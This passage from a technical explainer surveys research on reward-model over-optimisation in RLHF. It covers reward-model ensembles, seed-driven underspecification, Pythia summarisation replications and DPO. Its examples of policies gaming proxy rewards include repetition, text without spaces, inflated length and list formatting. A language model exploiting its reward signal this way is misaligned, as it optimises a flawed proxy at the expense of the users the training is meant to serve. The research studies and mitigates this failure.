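These two differences are enough to produce different reward models. The scoring layer starts with random weights, so two proxies initially give the same response unrelated scores. Each training update depends on the weights left by the previous one, so a different order of pairs leads to a different final network. Training pushes the proxies to agree on responses like those in the pairs but constrains their scores for other responses much less.

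The team optimised against each of the five proxies separately and averaged the results, which it labelled "single reward model". Appendix E, which contains the reproduction, plots the average and standard deviation over five seeds for best-of-n and over three runs for PPO. The main PPO comparison of ensembles with single proxies uses three policy-training seeds. Most other PPO figures use one because the team saw little variation between policy seeds. One seed may be too few to detect small differences.

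The averages conceal differences between proxies. Separate curves for the 44-million-parameter proxies show that some over-optimised under best-of-n even with clean labels, while others did not. The proxy with the highest loss on unseen pairs was among those that did not. Coste and colleagues conclude that small differences in this loss do not predict which proxy will withstand optimisation. Gao and colleagues had suspected that proxies with equal loss would be equally robust. These five proxies share one size and the same data, so they cannot test that idea across different sizes and amounts of data, but they show that robustness can vary even when losses are close.

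The spread over seeds also leaves out how much the best-of-n results would change with a new batch of responses. The team stored 12,600 responses per prompt and used every proxy to rank the same ones, so the reported standard deviation measures only how much the proxies differ. A proxy's top-ranked response is in 99% of the possible selections of 12,500, so the final point on its curve is practically the gold score of one response per prompt, averaged over 1,000 prompts.

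### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose k proxies give a response the scores r₁ to r_k. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of turning these into one reward:

- **Mean:** (r₁ + … + r_k)/k.
- **Worst case:** the lowest of the k scores.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

The weight λ sets the price of disagreement. In this invented example there are three proxies, and λ is 0.5.

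| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy scores | 2.0, 2.2, 5.0 | 2.6, 2.7, 2.8 |
| Mean | **3.07** | 2.70 |
| Worst case | 2.0 | **2.6** |
| Variance | 1.88 | 0.01 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 3.07 − 0.5 × 1.88 = 2.13 | 2.70 − 0.5 × 0.01 = **2.70** |

The mean ranks A above B because one proxy's high score outweighs the lower scores from the other two. The other two rewards rank B higher, although the uncertainty-weighted reward does so only once λ exceeds about 0.2. If the score of 5.0 is a mistake, ranking B higher prevents the policy from exploiting it. But if A is excellent and only the third proxy scored it correctly, the policy is steered away from a good answer. Both conservative rewards therefore depend on unusually high scores being wrong more often than right.

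Averaging can help without any such caution. In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, the gold scores and the proxy's errors both had variance 1, and best-of-100 achieved an average gold score of 1.77. If five proxies have independent errors of that size, averaging them reduces the error variance to 0.2 and raises the average gold score to 2.29. A perfect proxy would achieve 2.51. The benefit shrinks as the errors become more correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share.

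If at least one proxy does not overrate a response, the worst-case reward, which is the lowest of the proxies' scores, does not overrate it either. If this holds for every response, a policy's average gold score is at least its average worst-case reward, so raising the worst-case average raises a lower bound on the gold average. That bound may still be well below the gold score another policy could achieve, because one overly harsh proxy is enough to give a good response a low worst-case reward.

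Both conservative rewards also need the proxies' scores to be on a common scale. Because raw scores have no fixed zero, one proxy might rank responses exactly as the others do but score each response three points lower. The worst-case reward, which takes the minimum, would then nearly always be that proxy's score. Afrin and Shihab avoid this in their analysis by shifting and rescaling each model's scores before combining them.

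Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rewards from one formula:

reward = −b · log(average of e^(−rᵢ/b) over the proxies).

The positive number b controls the degree of caution. The formula approaches the mean as b grows and the lowest score as b shrinks towards zero. For moderate caution, it is approximately the mean minus 1/(2b) times the variance, which is the uncertainty-weighted reward with λ = 1/(2b). The approximation is exact if the possible scores follow a normal distribution. With b = 1, or λ = 0.5, the full formula gives 2.47 for A and 2.70 for B. B still scores higher, but A's penalty is smaller than under the uncertainty-weighted reward.

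A large λ can make the variance penalty unreasonable. At λ = 1, A's reward falls to 1.19, although no proxy scored it below 2.0. Variance estimates from a few proxies are also imprecise. Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error at 71% for five proxies with normally distributed scores. The penalty may therefore be far too large for one response and too small for another, even if λ is well chosen on average.

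### Gains under best-of-n

With 44-million-parameter proxies and clean labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% above the single-proxy average. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75% (70% in the paper's abstract). The team observed no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500 with the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rewards, but did observe it with the mean reward when labels were noisy.

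These percentages compare an ensemble with the average of five single proxies, so an ensemble can show a large gain by avoiding the failures of the worst proxies, even if it doesn't beat the best one. A percentage change in reward also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Coste and colleagues therefore also report win rates, the share of prompts on which the gold model scored the ensemble's response higher than a single proxy's. The best-of-n win rates are for n = 12,500.

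| Proxy size and labels | Method | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million, clean | Best-of-n | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| 44 million, noisy | Best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| 7 million, noisy | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| 1.3 billion, noisy | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| 44 million, clean | PPO | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| 44 million, noisy | PPO | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
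| 7 million, noisy | PPO | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, noisy | PPO | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

The standard deviation across the five single proxies is 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points for best-of-n and 2.9 to 3.7 for PPO. The ensemble's 58% win rate is a modest advantage compared with its 75% higher average score. This difference may arise because the ensemble mainly avoids a minority of very bad responses, or because the single-proxy average was close to zero.

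In the table's best-of-n results, the plain mean of the five proxies does nearly as well as the conservative rewards in most rows, so most of the gain seems to come from using more than one proxy. Combining them conservatively matters more under PPO. With the smallest proxies, the mean is no better than a single proxy, while the two conservative rewards win 58% to 59% of comparisons.

### PPO and the KL penalty

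Under PPO without a KL penalty, the conservative rewards achieved higher final gold scores than the mean or a single proxy, but some over-optimisation remained. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, removed it without a noticeable loss of quality.

With noisy labels, a single proxy needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, and its final gold score was considerably lower than with weaker penalties. The main comparison used the penalty that gave each method its best final gold score, which for a single proxy was 0.01, 20 times smaller. A policy held close to its starting point avoids the decline partly because its gold score rises less in the first place. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping.

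Comparing gold scores after a fixed number of steps favours ensembles, because a single-proxy run would look better if stopped at its peak. In practice, however, developers have no gold model to locate the peak, so a method that does not depend on stopping at the right time is still valuable. Coste and colleagues extended their noisy-label runs to 10,000 steps with a penalty of 0.01, and the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best. In the later paper *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), however, a worst-case ensemble still over-optimised on AlpacaFarm with a different proxy and gold model.

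The penalty weights do not carry over directly to other experiments, because a given weight, such as 0.01, has a weaker effect when the reward differences between responses are larger. Dubois and colleagues settled on 0.02 with human preferences and 0.002 with simulated ones, and noted that suitable values depend on the scale of the reward and on when training stops.

The KL divergences in the PPO plots need similar caution. The usual estimate averages log(π/π₀) over sampled responses, but it varies a lot between samples and can be negative. Coste and colleagues instead averaged half the square of that logarithm. The two estimates agree for small changes to the policy but can differ greatly for large ones. If the logarithm were 10 for every response, the true divergence would be 10 nats and this estimate would be 50. The PPO plots run up to 150 on this scale, which is not comparable with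 the 8.4 nats of best-of-n.

### Evidence that policies exploit disagreement

Penalising variance makes sense if an unrestrained policy moves towards responses on which the proxies disagree. The team checked this by measuring the variance of the proxies' scores during PPO. When the policy optimised the mean, the variance almost tripled with clean labels. With noisy labels, it started much higher and grew to about two and a half times its initial value. Under the uncertainty-weighted reward with λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20% with noisy labels, which is unsurprising because that reward penalises variance directly. The growth under the mean is better evidence, because the mean does not reward disagreement.

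The benefits persisted with 35% label noise, with different amounts of preference data, and with proxies nearly as large as the policy. For the 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, the team doubled PPO training to 6,000 steps because the policy was changing more slowly. Four proxies did noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little. Many values of λ worked, and 0.5 was best for best-of-n. The length of proxy training may matter more, since *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), which also uses 25% label noise, reports that its ensemble needed at least three passes through the data to prevent over-optimisation.

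Sample answers show the improvement from ensembles and the limits of the gold model. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO against a single proxy named the right one, then repeated that it was "a major hub" until the answer ran to a long paragraph. The ensemble policies repeated themselves much less, but their facts were unreliable. Across best-of-n and PPO, the ensemble answers that named Seattle-Tacoma put it anywhere from 10.7 to 70 miles away.

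## Twenty-five reward models that differ only by seed

The five proxies in each of Coste and colleagues' ensembles started from the same pretrained Pythia network, so all five could inherit its faults. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research measured the effect of this shared pretraining in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They repeated the pretraining with different seeds, then compared ensembles built from one pretraining run with ensembles built from several.

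### Five pretraining runs, five fine-tunings each

The reward models are T5 models of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). At each size, the team pretrained five models from scratch on C4, a large collection of web text, changing only the pretraining seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text the model read. The team then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, changing only the reward-model seed. This produced 25 reward models for every combination of task and size, or 225 in all.

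There were three tasks:

- TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation task, with its human preference pairs.
- Helpfulness, a set of conversations with an assistant in which people marked the better next reply. The team used half of its 44,000 examples for the reward models and half for the policies.
- XSum/NLI, the summarisation of news articles, where the reward is a model's estimate of whether the article supports the summary. These reward models learn from single labelled examples instead of pairs.

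The preference labels came from people, so no gold model defined true quality. To measure quality, the team trained the largest T5 as a reward model, which this section calls the evaluator. It was trained on the same human labels as the proxies, so it could share their errors. As a check, the team also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those labels, to compare responses from the trained policy and the starting model. The policies were a 770-million-parameter T5 for the two summarisation tasks and a very small PaLM 2 model for Helpfulness.

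Combining scores from different reward models requires a shared zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not set. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the loss, 0.01 · (r(x, A) + r(x, B))², which pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

The 25 reward models in each setting were almost equally accurate on held-out examples. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of their accuracy, in per cent.

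| Reward model | TL;DR | Helpfulness | XSum/NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.7 | 86.7 ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3 ± 0.7 | 68.5 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4 ± 0.8 | 69.2 ± 0.6 | 91.3 ± 0.5 |
| Evaluator (one model) | 79.5 | 71.5 | 92.9 |

Reward models with equal accuracy can still make different judgements. If two models were each right about 70% of pairs but made no errors in common, they would disagree on 60% of pairs. To see how often reward models differ in use, the team had each one choose among 16 responses sampled from the starting model. The next table shows how often two reward models picked the same response. By chance, they would agree about 6% of the time.

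| Reward model | TL;DR, same pretraining | TL;DR, different pretraining | Helpfulness, same pretraining | Helpfulness, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 69.5% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| 770 million | 65.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| 3 billion | 56.7% | 40.0% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Larger models were no more consistent on TL;DR, and models from the same pretraining run agreed less often at larger sizes.

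Two reward models can pick different responses without harm if the responses are equally good, so the team had the other reward models score each winner. With 3-billion-parameter models on TL;DR, choosing the best of 64 summaries raised the average score from the reward model that chose them by 2.21 points. The gain was 1.96 points (89% as large) when scored by reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, and 1.68 points (76%) when scored by those from independently pretrained networks. For the smallest models, these shares were 94% and 80%.

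A developer who checks a proxy with another reward model built on the same network will therefore underestimate over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect this happened in an earlier assistant-training experiment, where the two reward models learned from separate halves of the preference data but had the same pretraining data.

### Underspecification

The explanation draws on *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, even with the same training data and type of model. An arbitrary choice such as the seed then determines which of these models the developer gets, and they may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

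One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, which is one divided by the length of an infection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cases grow by 10% a day. Early case counts would fit both a transmission rate of 0.3 with infections lasting 5 days and a rate of 0.15 with infections lasting 20 days, but in the standard model of an epidemic, the first pair leads to a peak with 6% of the population infected at once and the second to a peak of 30%.

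D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in language models, using a forerunner of the 25-model design. They took five pretraining runs of BERT, an early Google language model, and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on one standard test ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%. Accuracy varied much more on tests with misspellings, irrelevant additions or misleading word overlap, and models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another. Standard accuracy predicted accuracy on these harder tests poorly, with rank correlations that were mostly close to zero and never exceeded 0.43.

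Underspecification is different from a conflict between the training data and the developer's goal. If annotators favour long answers, for example, a reward model that fits their labels well will favour length whatever its seed. An ensemble can average away errors that vary with the seed, but not errors that the data produce in every member.

### How a policy becomes tuned to its own reward model

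Reinforcement learning makes seed-dependent errors matter more. At first the policy writes responses much like those of the starting model, and its proxy overrates a few of them. Training makes similar responses more common in the next batch, including some that the proxy overrates even further. Reward models with different errors do not score these responses as highly.

Eisenstein and colleagues tracked this on TL;DR. Every 2,000 training steps, they sampled five summaries of each validation post from the current policy and ranked them with each reward model. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For five summaries, it equals 1 − D/20, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. If two rankings differ only in the order of the top two summaries and the order of the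 bottom two, D is 4 and the correlation is 0.8.

The average correlation fell as training went on, especially under a weak KL penalty. It was also substantially lower for reward models from different pretraining runs than for those that shared one. The team plotted these correlations as curves, without numerical values. Part of the fall could instead be because a policy's outputs often become more alike during training, and five similar summaries are harder to rank consistently. That would not explain why the correlation was lower between reward models with different pretraining. *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, an earlier workshop version of the work, also reports that the reward model's pretraining seed heavily influenced the resulting policies.

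To estimate how much each kind of seed contributes, we can treat each score as the sum of four independent, normally distributed parts: true quality, an error shared by all the reward models, an error shared by those from the same pretraining run, and an error specific to one fine-tuning run. Best-of-n then raises each part in proportion to its variance, as in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart. For the 3-billion-parameter models on TL;DR, about 11% of the apparent gain comes from the fine-tuning error and 13% from the pretraining error. The other 76% combines true quality and the error shared by all the models, and comparing these models with one another cannot separate the two.

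### Which seed to vary in an ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues built some ensembles from five reward models that shared a pretraining run, and others from five that each had a different pretraining run. The table shows best-of-n results using the mean of the five scores as the reward, with n = 64 for TL;DR and n = 32 for Helpfulness. Each figure is the share of prompts on which the evaluator scored the chosen response above one from the starting model.

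| Task and proxy size | One proxy | Five proxies, one pretraining run | Five proxies, five pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

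On TL;DR, ensembles gained more than twice as much over a single proxy when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they were fine-tuned from the same run. The four-part calculation predicts a similar advantage. Averaging five members divides the variance of the fine-tuning error by five, but it reduces the pretraining error only if the members' pretraining differs. Across the six rows, the predicted gain from five pretraining runs is 1.8 to 4.1 times the gain from five fine-tunings of one run. In the evaluator's average scores, the ratio ranges from 1.7 to 4.8, and the rows are in nearly the same order. The calculation is crude, but it suggests that ordinary averaging of independent errors accounts for most of the difference.

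On TL;DR, an ensemble of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter reward models did about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model, and on Helpfulness the ensemble did slightly better. Downloading a larger pretrained model, if one is available, is much easier than pretraining five smaller ones. The rule for combining scores mattered less than which models were in the ensemble. Among the mean, the median, the minimum and the mean minus the standard deviation, the mean was usually the best or close to it.

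Reinforcement learning moved the policies further and produced declines. The next table gives the evaluator's average Helpfulness score for policies trained against 220-million-parameter proxies, with a separate policy for each KL penalty weight.

| Penalty weight β | One proxy | Five proxies, one pretraining run | Five proxies, five pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
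| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Under a strong penalty, the three rewards gave similar results. As the penalty weakened, policies trained on a single proxy deteriorated first, and those trained on ensembles from five pretraining runs kept their quality longest. With these ensembles, the evaluator's scores declined only when the members were the smallest models. But with 3-billion-parameter proxies on TL;DR and the weakest penalty, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same, 2.36 and 2.37. On XSum/NLI, all ensembles helped only a little, and it hardly mattered which seed varied.

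For the 3-billion-parameter proxies, the team also evaluated outputs with PaLM 2, and the results were broadly similar. Under best-of-n, ensembles did significantly better than single proxies on both tasks. Varying the pretraining seed gave a further significant gain on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness. For the policies trained by reinforcement learning, PaLM 2 detected more over-optimisation than the evaluator did. This fits the suspicion that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the proxies misses some of their errors.

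### Errors that averaging leaves in place

To find errors that ensembles miss, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which the trained policies' outputs had come to differ sharply from the preference data. They then tracked five such changes in policies trained on single 770-million-parameter proxies and on the mean of five with different pretraining seeds:

- On Helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose to about half. In the preference data it was about 8%, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
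- On TL;DR, summaries grew to about twice their original length. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing close to that length.
- TL;DR summaries also copied more from the post. The longest sequence of characters shared with it, in order but not necessarily without gaps, doubled.
- On XSum/NLI, summaries quickly became shorter.
- They also left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is less likely to contradict the article.

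The summarisation changes appeared with the ensemble and with all its members. The share of answers formatted as lists rose to about half with only three of the five members, but it was just as high with the ensemble, so averaging did not remove an error that most members had. The lists are also harder to blame on the annotators, because list format was equally common among the answers they preferred and those they rejected.

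Penalising disagreement would not necessarily help either. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier work in which ensembles estimated uncertainty well near the boundary between two labels but underestimated it far from the training data. As an invented example, suppose all the proxies reward length and differ only slightly in how much. Each extra sentence adds about one point to a summary's score, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between proxies. L extra sentences then add L points on average, with a variance of 0.01L². An uncertainty-weighted reward with λ = 0.5 is L − 0.005L², which keeps rising until the summary is 100 sentences too long.

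An earlier attempt to use disagreement to detect errors had also failed. In 2022, Gleave and Irving trained ensembles of language reward models and used the members' disagreement to choose which responses people should label next. According to Afrin and Shihab, this worked no better than choosing at random, and disagreement was only weakly related to actual error. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the members sharing a pretrained model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble reduces reward hacking if its members are unbiased, but warns that members fine-tuned from one base model may develop correlated errors and fail to reduce it.

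### How ensembles have done since

The team released all 15 pretrained T5 models for others to build on. Much of the later work has instead tried to make ensembles use fewer computing resources. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys designs whose members share one network and differ only in their scoring layers or in small trainable additions, and others that average the weights of several reward models into one. Eisenstein and colleagues note that designs with small additions or averaged weights vary only the fine-tuning, so the members keep any errors from pretraining.

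Two experiments from 2026 used ensembles as a baseline, and in both the ensemble did worse than a single proxy on at least one main measure. Ono and colleagues trained policies against three proxies with different reward-model seeds, using an uncertainty-weighted reward. The table compares this ensemble with the plain optimiser, Dr. GRPO, which used one proxy. Each figure is the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer. Ensemble results without a standard deviation come from a single run.

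| Dataset and policy | Starting model | Plain optimiser | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0 ± 5.4% | 6.1 ± 3.6% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9 ± 3.1% | 59.6 ± 5.3% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6 ± 6.5% | 38.1% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 3B | 35.6% | 89.9 ± 2.3% | 81.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9 ± 5.1% | 38.3% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B | 47.9% | 42.3 ± 4.0% | 46.9% |

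On AlpacaFarm, the plain optimiser made the policies worse, while the ensemble kept them close to their starting level. On TL;DR, the ensemble trailed the plain optimiser every time, and with Pythia 1B it left the policy well below its starting point. One of that policy's summaries began with a relevant sentence and then repeated the word "help" until it ran out of space. A judge from an unrelated model family also scored the ensemble lower, at 3.5% against 13.3% for the plain optimiser, so the low score was not specific to the gold model.

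The size of the ensemble's proxies does not explain the Pythia 1B result. Its three proxies had 410 million parameters each, while the plain optimiser's single proxy had 1 billion, but an ensemble of three 1-billion-parameter proxies still reached only 5.9%. The number of proxies may have contributed, since Coste and colleagues had found that four worked noticeably better than three. But an ensemble with too few proxies should behave more like a single proxy, and this one did much worse than a single proxy.

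Tuning is a more likely cause. Ono and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation, whereas Coste and colleagues had subtracted a multiple of the variance, so a weight that suits one version may not suit the other. Ono's team chose every method's settings by gold win rate, but listed the values it tried for every method except the ensemble. If the weight is too large, a policy can get a higher reward by writing text that all the proxies score alike than by writing well. This could have produced the repetitive summary, or all three proxies could have scored it too highly. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

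The proxies were also trained for different numbers of epochs. For TL;DR, Ono and colleagues trained theirs for one epoch of preference data, while Coste and colleagues had used five, and another study had found that its ensemble needed at least three. On AlpacaFarm, where Ono's ensemble beat the plain optimiser, the proxies were trained for three epochs. The two datasets differ in too many other ways to tell whether the longer training explains that result.

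The comparison also depends on when training stops. On Pythia 1B, the plain optimiser's win rate peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%. Ono and colleagues do not report a peak for the ensemble, so it may also have scored much better earlier in the run.

Wang and colleagues tried a more diverse ensemble in October 2026. They put scores from a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy on a common scale, then trained a Qwen policy on the lower of the two. Language-model judges preferred the resulting policy's answers to the starting model's 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for policies trained on the Qwen proxy alone. But the average score from the gold models was higher for the ensemble, at 1.78 against 1.67 for the single proxy. The share of the proxy gain without a matching gain in gold reward fell from 41% to 22%.

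The ensemble's answers were much longer, averaging 728 tokens compared with 424. The two proxies reward different things, and an answer can satisfy both by including everything that either one rewards. This could explain the extra length, but Wang and colleagues did not test it. Their ensemble result also comes from two runs with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, although both must have scored below the single-proxy average. The lower judged quality is therefore weaker evidence against ensembles than the Pythia 1B result. The ensemble also used the minimum of two scores, whereas the mean of five had done best in most of Eisenstein and colleagues' comparisons.

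Averaging across model families has also failed to prevent over-optimisation, in a somewhat different setting. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward was the average log-probability that four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, assigned to "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the average reward kept rising. The evaluators had not been trained on preference pairs, and one was the policy itself, so training could change how solutions were scored as well as the solutions themselves.

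## Summarisation with Pythia: repeated pipelines, and decline without a separate reward model

The ensemble experiments mainly varied the reward model's seed. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, instead repeated the whole pipeline from supervised fine-tuning onwards, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and four seeds at each size. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained the same three sizes on the same task, TL;DR summarisation, without a separate reward model, and found that quality still rose and then fell.

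### Twelve repetitions of the pipeline

Stiennon and colleagues had found with OpenAI's models that larger models trained by RLHF write better summaries, and Huang and colleagues wanted to reproduce this result in the open. They fine-tuned each Pythia model on 116,722 human-written summaries and trained a proxy of the same size on 92,858 human preference pairs. They then ran PPO for a million generated summaries, with a KL penalty weight of 0.05. GPT-3.5 compared the final summaries with the human-written ones.

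Win rates rose with model size, and GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy almost 80% of the time. The paper plots the other win rates without tabulating them, but it describes a failure at the smallest size, where two of the four 1-billion-parameter policies won less than 20% of their comparisons.

Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) gives exact win rates, judged by GPT-4, for policies trained with RLOO instead of PPO, using the same starting models and proxies. The 1-billion-parameter starting model won 21.3% of comparisons, and RLOO raised this to 40.1%. At 6.9 billion parameters, the RLOO policy won 78.7%. The two failed PPO runs therefore probably ended no better than they began, although this comparison is rough because the judge was different.

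### High reward and unreadable summaries

The failed runs achieved a higher reward after the KL penalty, the quantity PPO was maximising, than the other 1-billion-parameter runs, even though their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85 nats. At a penalty weight of 0.05, a divergence of 85 nats reduces the reward by 4.25 points, or about two and a half standard deviations of the small proxies' scores on validation pairs. The proxy scores must have risen enough to outweigh this penalty. However, the summaries had lost the spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

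| Proxy size | Accuracy on human labels | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8 ± 0.2% | about 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9 ± 0.3% | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9 ± 0.4% | 76.7% |

The standard deviations are across the four seeds. The four smallest proxies were almost equally accurate, so accuracy did not predict which runs would fail. They also disagreed with GPT-3.5 on more than half of the pairs. The accuracy and disagreement figures can both be true of the same pairs if GPT-3.5 disagreed with the human labels on at least 23% of them, which would not be unusual. Some of the low win rate at this size may therefore reflect differences in how the proxy and GPT-3.5 judge summaries, but such differences hardly explain the text without spaces.

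Differences in reward scale, which change the effect of a fixed penalty weight, do not explain the failures either. The standard deviation of the scores was 1.66 for the smallest proxies, which falls between the 1.36 for the middle size and the 1.91 for the largest.

Small models may be more prone to this failure, but twelve runs are weak evidence. If two failures were distributed at random across the twelve runs, there would be a 9% chance of both occurring among the four smallest models.

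The spread also cannot be traced to one stage, because each run used the same seed for supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and PPO. Changing the seed changed the starting model, which also initialised the proxy and served as the reference for the KL penalty. A failed run may have had an exploitable proxy, a poor starting model or unlucky samples during PPO. Running PPO several times from one starting model against one proxy would isolate the effect of PPO sampling. The pretraining seed and the preference pairs did not contribute to the spread, because all runs at a given size began from the same downloaded Pythia model and used the pairs released by Stiennon and colleagues. Those pairs contain no Pythia summaries, so from the first step of PPO every proxy was scoring text from a source it had not been trained on.

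### Implementation details that change PPO

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details that descriptions of the algorithm usually leave out. Three of them clearly affect what PPO rewards or how it updates the policy.

The proxy's score for a summary is the number it produces at the marker that ends the summary. Training does not constrain the numbers at other positions, which are almost always negative, so a summary without an end marker has no valid score. A common shortcut in training code makes such summaries more likely by also using the end marker as padding, the filler that brings all examples in a batch to the same length. Training ignores padding, so it ignores the real end marker too, and the summarising model never learns to stop.

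Huang and colleagues gave padding its own marker. During PPO, they gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary that had not ended within 53 tokens. They first shifted each proxy's scores to average 0 on human-written summaries, so that −1 would be a comparable penalty for every proxy.

PPO limits its updates using the probability that the current policy gives a token, divided by the probability the token had when it was sampled. Before any update, this ratio should be exactly 1. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same weights give different probabilities on each pass. The ratio can then differ from 1 before any update, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off at every stage.

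Rounding can cause a similar error. Using bf16, a 16-bit number format common in training, Hugging Face found ratios between 0.89 and 1.09 in a short example before any update had taken place. PPO can discard a token's update when its ratio falls outside 0.8 to 1.2, and this removed about 3% of the data. RLOO uses one ratio for the whole response, which is the product of the token ratios, so the small errors can build up. It lost 20% to 40% of the data. (One printed example, a ratio of 12.2, has another cause: one of the two sums behind it leaves out a token.)

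**Reward whitening** is an optional step that divides the rewards in each small batch by their standard deviation. Huang and colleagues trained policies with and without it. Policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons, but among summaries of similar length the two groups did about equally well. GPT-3.5 may favour long summaries, or the longer ones may really be better. Either way, whitening can change the measured win rate by changing summary length, even though it seems to concern only numerical stability.

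### How DPO turns the policy into a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate proxy or reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the ideal policy under a KL penalty:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

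r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. If A is the preferred response and B the rejected one, the DPO loss is −log σ(z), where

z = β log(π(A|x)/π₀(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π₀(B|x)).

The policy thus defines an implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)). A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it much more probable than it was under the starting model.

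The formula also shows why β controls drift. For A to lead by one point, training must multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by e^(1/β). That factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5 but about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the same pairs as their proxies, in the same order. Although the two losses have the same form, the DPO models' implicit rewards were less accurate than the proxies on validation pairs at all three sizes and with all four seeds. One reason the researchers suspect is that a proxy can change its score easily through its final layer, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

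### Quality can peak a quarter of the way through the data

*Direct Preference Optimization* ended by asking whether a slight late decline in its own results was over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues took up this question in 2024 with three objectives, which differ in how they treat the gap z:

- DPO uses −log σ(z), which keeps falling as the gap widens.
- Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses (z − 1)², which penalises a gap on either side of 1.
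- Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses max(0, 1 − z), which gives no further reason to widen the gap after it reaches 1.

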